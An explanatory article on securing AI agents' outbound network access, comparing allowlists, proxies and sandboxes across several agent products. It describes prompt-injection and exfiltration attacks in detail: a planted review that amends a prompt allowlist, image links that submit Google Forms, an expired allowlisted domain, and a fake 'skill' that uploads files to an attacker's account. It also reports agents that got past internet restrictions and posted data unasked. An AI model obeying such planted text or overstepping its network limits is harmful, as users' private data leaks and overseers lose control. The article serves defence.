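# Tool-access security for AI agents: domain allowlists, DNS-rebinding defence and per-service credentials

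## What can go wrong when an AI agent calls an outside system?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, ordinary software performs the action and returns the result as text, and the model generates its next step from that result. Many of these tools reach systems that other people run, such as ticket trackers, monitoring services, code hosts and cloud providers. Most of that traffic uses HTTP, the protocol behind the web.

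Three controls act directly on those HTTP requests. A domain allowlist lists the only hosts the agent's software may connect to. A DNS-rebinding defence stops an approved domain name from resolving to a forbidden network address. A per-service credential works at only one service, so a copy of it is useless anywhere else. The attacks these controls defend against are older than language models, as the security firm Bishop Fox points out. With agents, however, the program that chooses the destination now takes some of its direction from text that strangers wrote.

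### The path of one request

Suppose a company's operations agent reads alerts from a monitoring service, opens tickets in a tracker, and restarts servers through a cloud provider's API, the interface the provider offers to other programs. One night, the agent receives an alert that the server web-3 has run out of disk space. It should open a ticket, and the request takes the following path.

1. The model proposes a tool call. It writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool, `create_ticket`, and gives a title and a description. The model has no network connection of its own, so nothing happens until other software acts on this text.
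2. Software builds a URL. The tool's code joins a host name from its configuration, `tickets.example.com`, to a path such as `/api/issues`. In a looser design the model supplies the whole URL, host included. Either way, this step settles **which name** the request is for.
3. DNS, the internet's directory of host names, turns the name into a numeric address, say 203.0.113.20. Whoever controls the domain's DNS records controls the answer, and can give a different one a second later. This step settles **which address** the software will contact.
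4. TLS, the encryption layer under secure web traffic, opens the connection. The machine at the other end presents a certificate for `tickets.example.com`, and the software checks it. A valid certificate shows that the machine speaks for that name. It is no evidence that the agent ought to be talking to it, since an attacker can easily obtain a valid certificate for a domain of their own.
5. Headers, the lines of metadata at the top of an HTTP request, carry a credential. Usually it is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, much as a banknote does. The token settles **which authority** the request has: whether it can open a ticket, or also delete the whole project.

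The tracker checks the token, creates the ticket and sends back a reply, which the model reads before its next step.

The name, address or authority can be wrong even when the other two are right. An approved name may resolve to a machine inside the company's private network. A request may reach the right service with a token that permits far more than the task needs. The reply may also be a redirect, which is an instruction to fetch another URL. The software then goes back to step 2 and has to determine the name, address and authority again.

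### Hosts, clients, servers and upstream services

Companies increasingly connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that saves them from writing a separate integration for every pair of agent and tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application. It creates the clients and, according to the MCP documentation, controls their permissions and handles the user's consent. A client is the component inside the host that passes tool calls to a server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and carries them out, usually by calling a separate system, the upstream service, to perform the requested operation.

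In the example, the operations application is the host. One of its clients talks to a ticket server, which offers `create_ticket`, and the company's tracker is the upstream service. A single tool call can therefore involve two network requests, one from client to server and one from server to upstream service. Each has its own name, address and credential, so a token that is right for one request can be wrong for the other.

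Syed (2026) describes two assumptions in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, an individual draft with no standing as a standard. The host relies on the server to keep a tool's effects within their stated scope, and the server relies on the host to send vetted parameters. Syed finds that both assumptions often fail in practice. The second looks especially weak because a language model generates the parameters, so anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence them. Syed therefore wants servers to treat every parameter as untrusted.

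### Requests that the attacker could not send

Suppose the operations agent can also open links, because alerts often link to a graph. An attacker puts their own link in an alert, and the agent's software fetches it. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a trusted program send a request to a destination the attacker chooses. The program can reach destinations that the attacker can't reach directly, such as internal services, administrative pages and loopback addresses like 127.0.0.1, which a machine uses to connect to itself. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

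The most important destination is the cloud metadata service, where a virtual machine at a cloud provider can usually look up facts about itself. Its address, 169.254.169.254, is reachable only from inside that machine. The service can also return the machine's own credentials. If the operations agent runs on a machine with permission to restart servers, a forged request to the metadata service may let the attacker restart them without involving the agent again.

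SSRF has turned up in widely used tools. Syed cites public reports about a page-fetching server in the MCP project's own repository, where the code passed a URL to an HTTP client without checking the address behind it. Syed also cites reports about Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a browser. The browser case may be worse, since a browser can hold the user's logged-in sessions.

### Why the model cannot be the boundary

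An obvious remedy is to instruct the model to contact only certain hosts. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tested this in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*. They built TicketOracle, a small web application whose agent answers questions about concerts. The agent had one tool, which fetched any URL the model supplied. The same machine ran an administrative interface that accepted connections only from 127.0.0.1 and could list users' phone numbers or delete their accounts. In April 2026, the researchers ran the agent with each of seven models and tried each attack ten times per model.

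In the first set of attacks, the attacker typed requests into the chat, often posing as maintenance staff. They asked the model to probe a network port, read the user records, delete something, or trigger a change through a page that returned an empty reply. Five of the seven models complied with at least one kind of request. Llama 3.3 70B complied in all forty trials. Gemini 3 Pro Preview never probed a port, but it called the deletion page in all ten trials. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never complied. The empty-reply variant shows that an attacker can do damage without seeing any answer. The deletions went through an ordinary GET request, which is supposed only to read data. A read-only rule based on request type would therefore have stopped none of these attacks.

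The researchers then wrote an allowlist into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation, and told the model to refuse everything not on the list. Every direct attack failed. For a harder test, they used prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. They planted a concert review with a line saying that the allowlist now included the administrative page. When an innocent user asked what people thought of the concert, Llama fetched the administrative page and repeated the private records in all ten trials.

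| Model | Planted review, no list in the prompt | Planted review, list in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The other five models | 0 of 10 each | 0 of 10 each |

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian read the Llama row as a sign that the hardening amplified the attack, but the rise may be due to the extra wording aimed at the list in the second test's review. They also write that the list catches bad URLs before the model's reasoning can act on them, but in their set-up the list was text in a prompt, and only the model's reasoning applied it. Neither problem undermines their main conclusion that a prompt-level list is a guardrail and should not be treated as the security boundary. When a rule exists only as text, an attacker can write text that purports to amend it, and some models will follow the amended rule.

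There were too few trials to show that better models will reliably have good judgement, although the best evidence for this is that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every time. Zero successes in ten independent trials is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true attack success rate as high as 26%, and these trials were not independent because all ten ran in one conversation. The researchers also say that they did not try to optimise their attacks against the models.

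Attackers can also try repeatedly. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, argues that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email and banking, and that safety boundaries belong in code. Vardanyan founded a company that makes browser agents, so this is an industry view, but the arithmetic supports it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and a hundred attempts, that chance is about 63%. An operations agent may well read a hundred alerts in a day, and alerts often quote log lines, which can include text typed by any visitor to the company's website.

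Asking a person to approve each request is a partial answer at best. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which describes security features of the coding agent Claude Code, warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve.

Even if a model had perfect judgement, attackers could still exploit other weaknesses, such as a faulty tool. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a flaw that Snyk Labs, a security research group, found in an MCP server for Amazon's cloud. The server's tool was meant to run Amazon's command-line program, but it handled input so carelessly that if the input contained a semicolon followed by a second command, that command ran too. Instructions hidden in a repository file could get the model to supply such input. The model played only a small part, and the flaw would have existed whichever model was in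 use.

A package may also be malicious from the start or become malicious with an update. *MCP Security Best Practices* compares installing a community-made MCP server to installing an unaudited software package that can access your SSH keys, the files used to log in to remote machines. Such code runs with whatever access its process has. It can open a connection without a tool call, so the model can't prevent the connection by refusing to make one.

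Things can also go wrong without an attacker. In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Other incidents happened during ordinary searches. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. At the Department of Education, agents came across developer keys for government data, but gathered only public information. Network and credential controls still need to address agents that find working keys or send data somewhere unrequested, whatever the reason.

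### One layer for every tool

If the model cannot enforce the security boundary, ordinary software has to. This can be a hardened HTTP layer, a single shared piece of code or proxy that makes all three decisions for every tool. It compares the host name with the allowlist, checks the address that DNS returned and connects to that same address, and attaches only the credential that belongs to that service. If the reply is a redirect, it repeats all three steps for the new URL. If each tool did its own checking instead, the operations agent would have three sets of HTTP code, one each for monitoring, tickets and the cloud, perhaps written by three different people, and it would be only as safe as the least careful of them made it.

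Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend narrowing the model's role further. In their design, the model supplies an identifier, such as an event or ticket number, instead of a URL. The application validates the identifier and builds the request from it. They also recommend network rules that block all outgoing connections except those on an allowlist.

The network rules matter because shared code protects only the tools that use it. A hostile package can bypass the company's HTTP library and open its own connection. An egress proxy, a program outside the agent's reach that handles outbound connections, prevents this if the network offers no other way out.

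Anthropic built two proxies of this general kind for Claude Code. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that can reach the internet only through an outside proxy, which checks the requested domain. In the cloud version, a second proxy handles traffic to the code host GitHub. Software in the sandbox sends this proxy a limited credential. The proxy checks what the request would do, for instance whether it changes only the permitted branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token. Anthropic's account describes how the proxies check domain names and limit what requests can do, but it doesn't mention any check on the IP address that an approved domain resolves to.

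### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in TicketOracle was an outsider with no credentials and no access to the internal network, who could use the public chat, post a review, and guess that an administrative page might be at a predictable path. An operations agent has to withstand a somewhat stronger attacker, who can put text into the alerts, tickets and web pages the agent reads, and who owns a domain and controls its DNS answers. In the worse case, the attacker also controls the code of one tool, through a faulty or malicious package, and can read any credential that tool holds. A model acting outside its instructions counts as the same kind of attacker, because its requests look no different on the network.

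The layer can enforce its decisions only if this attacker cannot reach its code or configuration. The upstream services must also check the credentials they receive. Even then, the layer allows some harmful requests. If a planted alert leads the operations agent to restart a healthy production database, the layer allows the request because it goes to the right name at the right address, with a credential that the company issued for restarting servers.

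## How does a domain allowlist decide where an agent may connect?

With a domain allowlist, the enforcing software refuses every connection unless an entry on the list permits it, a policy called default deny. A blocklist permits everything except what its entries forbid. The operations agent's allowlist might hold three names, for the ticket tracker, the monitoring service and the cloud API. If an attacker registers a new domain tonight, the allowlist already excludes it, while a blocklist would permit it until someone at the company learned of the domain and added an entry.

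Many products for running agents don't deny connections by default. E2B gives each sandbox full outbound internet access unless the customer restricts it. In early 2026, Docker had an experimental sandbox whose default policy, according to its *Network policies*, permitted the public internet and blocked private and local addresses. Docker called the setting that allows everything by default "allowlist mode" and the one that blocks everything "denylist mode", the opposite of what most engineers mean by those terms. Docker's *Policies*, a later document, describes clearer choices. "Balanced" denies by default but allows a baseline list of common services, and "Locked Down" blocks all traffic, including traffic to the agent's model provider.

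### Four places to put the check

When the operations agent requests `https://tickets.example.com/api/issues`, four pieces of software could block it: the tool that builds the request, a proxy that forwards it, a firewall on the network route, and the DNS resolver that looks up the name.

A domain check in the tool's own code can use the most information, because that code has the full URL before encryption and the purpose of the call. AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) describes two such checks in Amazon's service for running agents. The agent can pass lists of domains to include or exclude with each search, and an administrator can set an allowlist at the gateway, the shared service that handles the calls. The model fills in the per-search lists, so only the administrator's list is a security boundary, and it covers only the search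 tool.

A forward proxy makes connections on behalf of other programs. To reach an HTTPS site through one, a client sends the proxy a CONNECT request with a host and port, such as `tickets.example.com:443`. The proxy checks these against its list, opens the connection if they are allowed, and relays encrypted bytes in both directions. Encryption hides the path, method and credential from the proxy. Programs usually find the proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, but they can ignore these variables. Blaxel, another sandbox provider, says in its *Proxy domains* documentation that its domain filter depends by default on tools respecting them.

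A firewall needs no such cooperation, because the network sends every packet through it. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* explains how to put AWS Network Firewall in front of a browser that an agent controls. The browser runs in a private subnet, a part of the network with no direct internet access, and the routing tables send its traffic to the firewall. The browser and the website first complete the TCP handshake, the short exchange of packets that opens a connection. The browser then begins the TLS connection by sending the host name it is requesting, usually unencrypted, in a field called the server name indication (SNI). The firewall reads this name and either forwards the traffic or drops it.

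A firewall that dropped everything from the first packet would block approved sites too, because the browser sends the site's name only after the handshake. AWS therefore tells customers to let the handshake finish and then drop unapproved connections. A more serious weakness is that the client writes the SNI itself, and the firewall doesn't check that the address on the packet belongs to that name. AWS warns that a manipulated name could get past the filter. The domain rules also apply by default only to traffic from the firewall's own private network, so traffic from other networks that share the firewall goes unfiltered until someone adds their address ranges.

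A filter at the DNS resolver refuses to look up names that are not on the list. It works for any protocol that starts with a lookup, including protocols whose traffic contains no domain name that a firewall can read. But it doesn't check the connection itself, so software that already has an IP address can bypass it. AWS recommends using its DNS filter alongside the firewall, because software could otherwise look up a blocked domain and connect directly to its IP address.

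| Where the check sits | What it sees | What it misses | How software can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's code | Full URL, method and purpose | Every other program | Open a connection outside the tool |
| Forward proxy | Host name and port | Path, method and credential, unless it decrypts | Ignore the proxy settings, if a direct route exists |
| Firewall reading SNI | The name the client states, and the address | Whether the two belong together | State an approved name and connect elsewhere |
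| DNS resolver | The name in each lookup | The connection itself | Use an IP address without a lookup |

### Claude Code's shell sandbox

Claude Code uses a forward proxy and removes the direct route around it. Anthropic documents the design in detail. When Claude runs a shell command such as `curl https://tickets.example.com/api/issues` in the sandbox, the following happens.

1. Claude Code starts the command without a direct route to the network. On Linux, the command gets its own network namespace, a private copy of the system's networking that has no connection to the real one. On macOS, the operating system's Seatbelt framework blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
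2. The program reads the proxy variables that Claude Code has set, and asks the proxy for `tickets.example.com`. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox, so the command can't change it.
3. The proxy compares the host name with the lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, the command waits for a decision.
4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its address, makes one further check on that address, and connects.

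A program that ignores the proxy variables therefore fails to connect, even if it is harmless. Most database drivers and the plain `ssh` program can't reach even an approved host from inside the sandbox, and neither can anything that uses a protocol other than TCP, such as `ping`. This matters for security because the usual remedy is to run the program outside the sandbox, where the allowlist has no effect.

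The list of allowed domains starts empty. In an ordinary interactive session, Claude Code asks the user for permission when a command first needs a new host. "Yes" permits the host for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" saves it for later sessions too. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Fewer prompts may reduce approval fatigue, so that people pay more attention to those that remain, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

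What happens to an unlisted host depends on the permission mode. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the proxy simply lets the connection through, so an allowlist in that mode restricts nothing by itself. Two settings make it a real default-deny list:

- `strictAllowlist` makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts in every mode, without asking. A user or an administrator can turn it on. A code repository can't turn it on or off, which is important because an attacker may have written the repository.
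- `allowManagedDomainsOnly` also refuses unlisted hosts, and limits the list to entries that an administrator has deployed. Without it, Claude Code merges lists from several settings files, so a developer can add hosts to the company's list. Developers can still add deny entries when this setting is on.

Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of a person. Claude attaches a list of hosts to each command that needs them, and the classifier judges the command and its hosts together. Approval opens those hosts only to that command while it runs, which is much narrower than a session-long approval. But the boundary again depends on model judgement, because one model proposes the exception and another grants it. Both strict settings turn these per-command lists off.

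### What the sandbox leaves out

The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files, fetching web pages and searching the web run outside it under separate permission rules, and the sandbox's domain allowlist doesn't limit the page-fetching tool. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session) also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access.

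For the operations agent, this could be a large gap. If the company runs its ticket server as a local MCP server, the server's requests to the tracker bypass the sandbox's proxy. A malicious update to that server could then connect to any host, including those not on the allowlist. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime, so that one boundary also covers the tools.

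Shell commands can also reach domains outside the allowlist. The sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless configured otherwise. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after asking the user. But if the user has a standing rule that allows every `curl` command, that rule also covers the retry, so `curl` runs with no network filter or prompt. Administrators can disable these retries and make Claude Code refuse to start when the sandbox is unavailable. A company that relies on the allowlist should probably do both.

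File restrictions support the network restrictions. A command that could edit Claude Code's settings files could add a host to its own allowlist, or install a hook that runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to those files, even in directories where the command may otherwise write.

### Matching a request against the list

Suppose the operations agent uses Claude Code with the strict allowlist on. The monitoring service has a subdomain for each region, and the company reaches two older machines by IP address. The administrator's entries are:

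- Allow `tickets.example.com:443`
- Allow `*.metrics.example.net`
- Allow `203.0.113.40:8443`
- Allow `[2001:db8::40]:443`
- Deny `admin.metrics.example.net`

Anthropic gives the matching rules in its settings reference. Applied to this list, they produce the following results.

| Requested destination | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `tickets.example.com`, port 443 | Connects | The name and port both match |
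| `tickets.example.com`, port 8080 | Refused | The entry permits only port 443 |
| `eu.metrics.example.net`, any port | Connects | The wildcard matches subdomains, and an entry without a port matches every port |
| `metrics.example.net` | Refused | The wildcard covers subdomains, so the bare name needs its own entry |
| `admin.metrics.example.net` | Refused | The deny entry overrides the wildcard |
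| `203.0.113.20`, the tracker's address | Refused | An entry for a name does not cover its address |
| `203.0.113.40`, port 8443 | Connects | The address and port both match |
| `2001:db8::40`, port 443 | Connects | The bracketed entry separates the address from the port |

The IPv6 entry has brackets because IPv6 addresses contain colons. Without them, `2001:db8::40:443` could mean port 443 at the address `2001:db8::40`, or a longer address ending in 443. In a deny list, Claude Code blocks every valid reading of such an entry. In an allow list, it takes the reading with a port if that one makes sense, and otherwise may drop the entry. A badly written entry is therefore more likely to cause a failed connection than to allow an unintended one unnoticed.

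The same allowlist entry can mean different things in other products. *Agent approvals & security* sets out the rules for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and GitHub documents the rules for its Copilot agent.

| Product | Entry for one exact host | Entry for subdomains only | Entry for a domain and its subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `example.com` | `*.example.com` | Two entries |
| OpenAI Codex | `example.com` | `*.example.com` | `**.example.com` |
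| Docker's experimental sandbox | `example.com` | `*.example.com` | Two entries |
| GitHub Copilot | A URL such as `https://example.com/` | None documented | `example.com` |
| AWS Network Firewall | `example.com` | None documented | `.example.com` |

An administrator who copies `example.com` from Claude Code to Copilot therefore also allows connections to every subdomain. That may be harmless when the company owns all of them, but some hosting services give each customer a subdomain, and one of those customers could be an attacker.

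The tools also handle ports differently. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that Codex converts host patterns to lower case and removes trailing dots and simple ports, so it would apparently drop a restriction to port 443 copied from Claude Code.

The products also resolve conflicts between allow and deny entries differently. In Claude Code and Codex, a deny entry always overrides an allow entry. In Docker's experimental sandbox, the most specific entry took precedence, so a customer could block `*.metrics.example.net` and still allow `eu.metrics.example.net`. In Claude Code or Codex, the same two entries block the European host too. Docker's rule makes exceptions easier to write, but a later, narrower allow entry can undo a ban unnoticed. Always giving deny entries precedence is safer when several people edit the list, because nobody can cancel another person's ban by adding an allow entry.

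### Reading inside the encrypted connection

An allowlist that checks only the domain name and port can't distinguish between different actions on the same site. The operations agent may need to download code from GitHub without being able to upload any, but downloads and uploads both go to `github.com` on port 443. To tell them apart, the proxy has to decrypt the request, a step called TLS termination.

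The proxy answers the client as if it were GitHub, using a certificate for `github.com` that it generated itself. The client would normally reject this certificate, but accepts it because the operator has installed the proxy's own certificate authority, which signed it, in the sandbox. The proxy decrypts the request, applies its rules, and opens a second encrypted connection, to the real GitHub.

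NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* describes the default policy for OpenShell, the company's sandbox for agents. For `github.com`, the policy permits GET requests that list a repository's branches and POST requests to `git-upload-pack`, the path Git uses for downloads despite its name. It disables `git-receive-pack`, the path for uploads. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes rules on query parameters, the values after the question mark in a URL. An operator could use these to permit downloads of only certain versions of a file.

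Rules that check only the HTTP method are less useful. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option in the cloud version of Codex that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods normally used for reading. This option would block the Git downloads that OpenShell permits, because they use POST. It would not have stopped TicketOracle's deletions, which used GET, so an operator who doesn't control the service also needs to check the paths.

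Termination complicates certificate handling and breaks some connections. Programs look for trusted certificate authorities in different places, so OpenShell has to set six environment variables to cover Node, Deno, curl, Git and others, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. Even with these set, a program with certificate pinning rejects the proxy's substitute certificate because it accepts only one it already expects. Some services also require the client to prove its identity with its own certificate, which the proxy can't do for it. Docker and NVIDIA both let operators exempt such hosts, but the proxy then can't inspect the requests or add credentials to them.

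The other drawback is that the proxy has access to every secret in the traffic, including bearer tokens, ticket text and customer records, so anyone who takes over the proxy can read them all. Someone who copies the certificate authority's private key and can intercept the traffic could impersonate any website to programs that trust that authority. OpenShell limits this damage by generating a new authority for each sandbox, so a stolen key is of little use outside that sandbox.

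Decrypting traffic to enforce path rules is easier to justify for a large shared site such as GitHub, where a rule on the host name alone permits a lot. For a tracker that the company runs itself, a narrow credential may restrict the agent just as well as path rules would, without a proxy that reads everything.

Docker's experimental sandbox and OpenShell decrypt traffic by default, but Claude Code doesn't. Claude Code has an experimental setting for decryption, but it's meant to let the proxy insert credentials that the agent never sees, so it adds no rules on content. Companies that want to inspect traffic can supply their own proxy, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and address check then don't apply to traffic sent to it. Claude Code has one proxy for HTTP and another for SOCKS, a more general proxy protocol. If a company replaces only one of them, a sandboxed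 command can use whichever is more permissive.

### How other products draw the boundary

OpenAI's Codex starts with the network off. On a user's own machine, two settings control network access. One turns it on for commands, and the other, `network_proxy`, restricts it to a list of domains but doesn't turn it on. Turning on only the first is the quickest way to fix a failed download, but it gives commands unrestricted access. If both are on and no domains are listed, Codex blocks all external destinations.

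The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. Setup scripts run first with full internet access and can use secrets, for instance to install private packages. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, turns the internet off before the agent starts. This split suits coding agents because much of their need for the network comes from installing software. It gives no protection against a malicious package that runs during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available. It would also do little for the operations agent, whose whole job is calling other systems.

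Users who do turn on internet access can choose a preset list of about seventy domains for common dependencies, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `microsoft.com`. OpenAI (2026) shows a much shorter list in an example policy for its own staff. That policy automatically allows one Microsoft login host and OpenAI's subdomains, blocks `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The example may be simplified, but OpenAI seems to regard the broad preset as a convenience and to prefer a tighter list for itself.

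GitHub's Copilot agent has a firewall that is on by default, with a recommended allowlist covering package registries, container registries and similar sources. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, where people review the agent's changes. The warning includes the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Reviewers are more likely to see it there than in a log. The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps, and GitHub says that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

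Since April 2026, administrators have been able to control this firewall across all of their organisation's repositories (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). They can also stop individual repositories from adding entries. By default, though, each repository still has its own settings, including whether the firewall is on, so a company that wants one policy has to change the default.

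AWS Network Firewall filters traffic for a whole network, so the allowlist applies to every program behind it. AWS's sample list includes `.amazonaws.com`, which the agent may need to reach Amazon's own services. AWS warns that this entry also covers public storage buckets and functions, which any Amazon customer can create, and recommends private connections to its services instead. Pages also load files from other domains. AWS notes that its documentation site may not display fully until the customer adds `cloudfront.net`, a content delivery network that serves many unrelated customers. Elsewhere, AWS advises customers to permit only the specific endpoints their agents need, but its examples show that a working list can quickly become broader than that.

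NVIDIA's OpenShell checks which program is connecting as well as the destination. It allows a connection only if both appear in the same policy block. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the package installers `pip` and `uv` can reach the Python package index, but a script using `curl` can't. To stop an attacker from replacing `pip` with another program of the same name, OpenShell records a cryptographic fingerprint of the file when it first runs and refuses the connection if the fingerprint later changes. It also blocks connections that bypass the proxy.

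Rules per program reduce the number of ways to reach each host, but an attacker can still misuse an approved program. OpenShell can accept a connection from an unlisted program if its parent or an earlier ancestor is on the list. If `pip` starts an installation script from a malicious package, the script may therefore inherit access to the package index. A rule for a general tool such as `curl` offers even less protection, since the agent can use `curl` to send almost anything.

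By default, OpenShell blocks unlisted hosts and asks an operator whether to admit them. But its rules on methods and paths start in audit mode, in which the proxy logs violations and still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends using this mode to learn what normal traffic looks like before switching to enforcement. That is sensible, but if the operator forgets to switch, the proxy will keep forwarding forbidden requests to approved hosts, even though the policy looks strict.

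Claude Code, Codex and Copilot leave MCP servers outside the boundary they place around shell commands. For an agent that works mostly through MCP, the better starting point is a boundary around the whole environment, as in AWS's network or an OpenShell sandbox. The shell-level sandbox can add tighter rules inside it.

### When an empty list allowed everything

An empty allowlist should block every connection. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records a flaw that came to light in December 2025 in the open-source package on which Anthropic built Claude Code's sandbox. If a policy contained no allowed domains, the package did not properly enforce the network sandbox, and code inside could make requests to the outside. An outside developer reported the problem, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16.

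The advisory attributes the flaw to a bug in the sandboxing logic but gives no details. Such a bug is easy to introduce when handling an empty allowlist, because programmers can take it to mean either that no host is permitted or that no filter has been configured. Blaxel deliberately chose the second reading, and its documentation states that an empty list of allowed domains permits everything not explicitly forbidden. Neither reading is wrong in itself, but an operator who assumes the first when the system uses the second has an allowlist that blocks nothing.

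INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 1.8 out of 10, or low severity. That seems too low for the users it affected. Someone who left the list empty to cut off the network had chosen the strictest policy available, and could have kept believing it was in force because every program that needed the network would have worked normally.

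People notice and fix an allowlist that blocks something they need, but ordinary use doesn't reveal one that allows connections it should block. Someone has to test for that on purpose. AWS's test script tries two approved sites and two unapproved ones, and reports a failure if either unapproved site loads.

The company could test the operations agent more fully by trying to reach an unlisted host, the tracker on the wrong port, the denied monitoring subdomain, and an outside IP address directly with the proxy variables removed. All four attempts should fail. The company should then repeat the test with an empty allowlist, and again after each update to the sandbox. The test commands have to run in the same environment as the agent's commands. In Claude Code, that means asking Claude to run them, because commands that a user types at its shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

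## How can data still leave through an allowlist?

An allowlist that passes all of these tests controls which host names a program can contact, but not who receives the data there. Suppose the company replaces its own ticket tracker with a hosted one that thousands of companies reach through the same name, `api.tracker.example`. An attacker opens a free account with the service and plants text in an alert that the agent will read. The text contains a key to the attacker's account and an instruction to file a ticket there containing customer records. If the agent follows it, the proxy finds the host name on the list and forwards the request.

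Security researchers call this unauthorised transfer exfiltration. Besides using shared services, an attacker can exploit web hosts that deliver a request to a different site from the one the filter checked. An attacker can also use DNS lookups, which carry information even when the network blocks every connection.

### Services where anyone can receive data

Many of the names that companies approve belong to services with open sign-up. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from a security firm, describes the common ones:

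- Companies allow the npm registry so that agents can install JavaScript packages. Anyone with a free account can also publish a package there, so injected instructions could make an agent publish private data in one.
- Agents need GitHub to download code, but they could also upload data to a public repository. An attacker can keep further instructions there for the agent to read.
- Google's document host, `docs.google.com`, also serves Google Forms, and the owner of a form can read whatever arrives through it.
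- Companies use wildcards such as `*.amazonaws.com` to reach their own cloud storage, but these also match other customers' storage, as AWS warns.

An operator who uses a preset allowlist may have approved several of these without deciding to. Codex's preset list contains `github.com` and `google.com`, and Docker's "Balanced" policy includes package managers and code hosts.

The Google Forms route has worked against at least two products. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. Its web page had a Content Security Policy, which lists the hosts the page may load content from, and the list included `docs.google.com`. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant's reply included an image link to the attacker's form, with text from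 other emails in the link. The browser tried to load the image, and that request submitted the form. The user didn't have to open the malicious email or click on anything. In one test, a single reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

The browser submitted the form with an ordinary GET request, so a read-only rule would not have stopped it. PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes the same route working in OpenAI's Codex four months later. PromptArmor told OpenAI on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed the problem by the time the report came out a month later.

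An approved domain can also change owners. The Hacker News (2025) reported on ForcedLeak, a flaw that the security firm Noma found in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. An attacker could hide instructions in a public enquiry form. When an employee asked the agent to process new enquiries, it would also collect confidential sales records and send them to a domain on Salesforce's allowlist. That domain's registration had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing a list of trusted URLs. Even a precise allowlist entry would not have prevented this attack, so someone also has to check periodically that each domain still belongs to the same party.

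### The Claude Cowork case

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user shares with it, and an allowlist restricts its outgoing connections. In January 2026, that list included `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork can't function without calling Anthropic's API.

Two days after Anthropic released a preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack through that entry (linked by Willison, 14 January 2026). A user shares a folder of confidential property files and uploads a document found online that poses as a "skill", a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. The document contains hidden text, which supplies the attacker's API key. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, the text tells Claude to use that key to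 upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's Files API, a service that stores documents for later use with Claude.

An upload goes to the account that the key belongs to, so the file arrived in the attacker's account. The attacker could then download it or ask Claude questions about it. The file in the demonstration was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork didn't ask for approval at any point.

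Of the three decisions behind each request, the name and the address were right, but the authority was wrong. Unusually, the attacker had supplied a credential instead of stealing one. A credential broker, which hides the user's key from the agent, would not have stopped this by itself.

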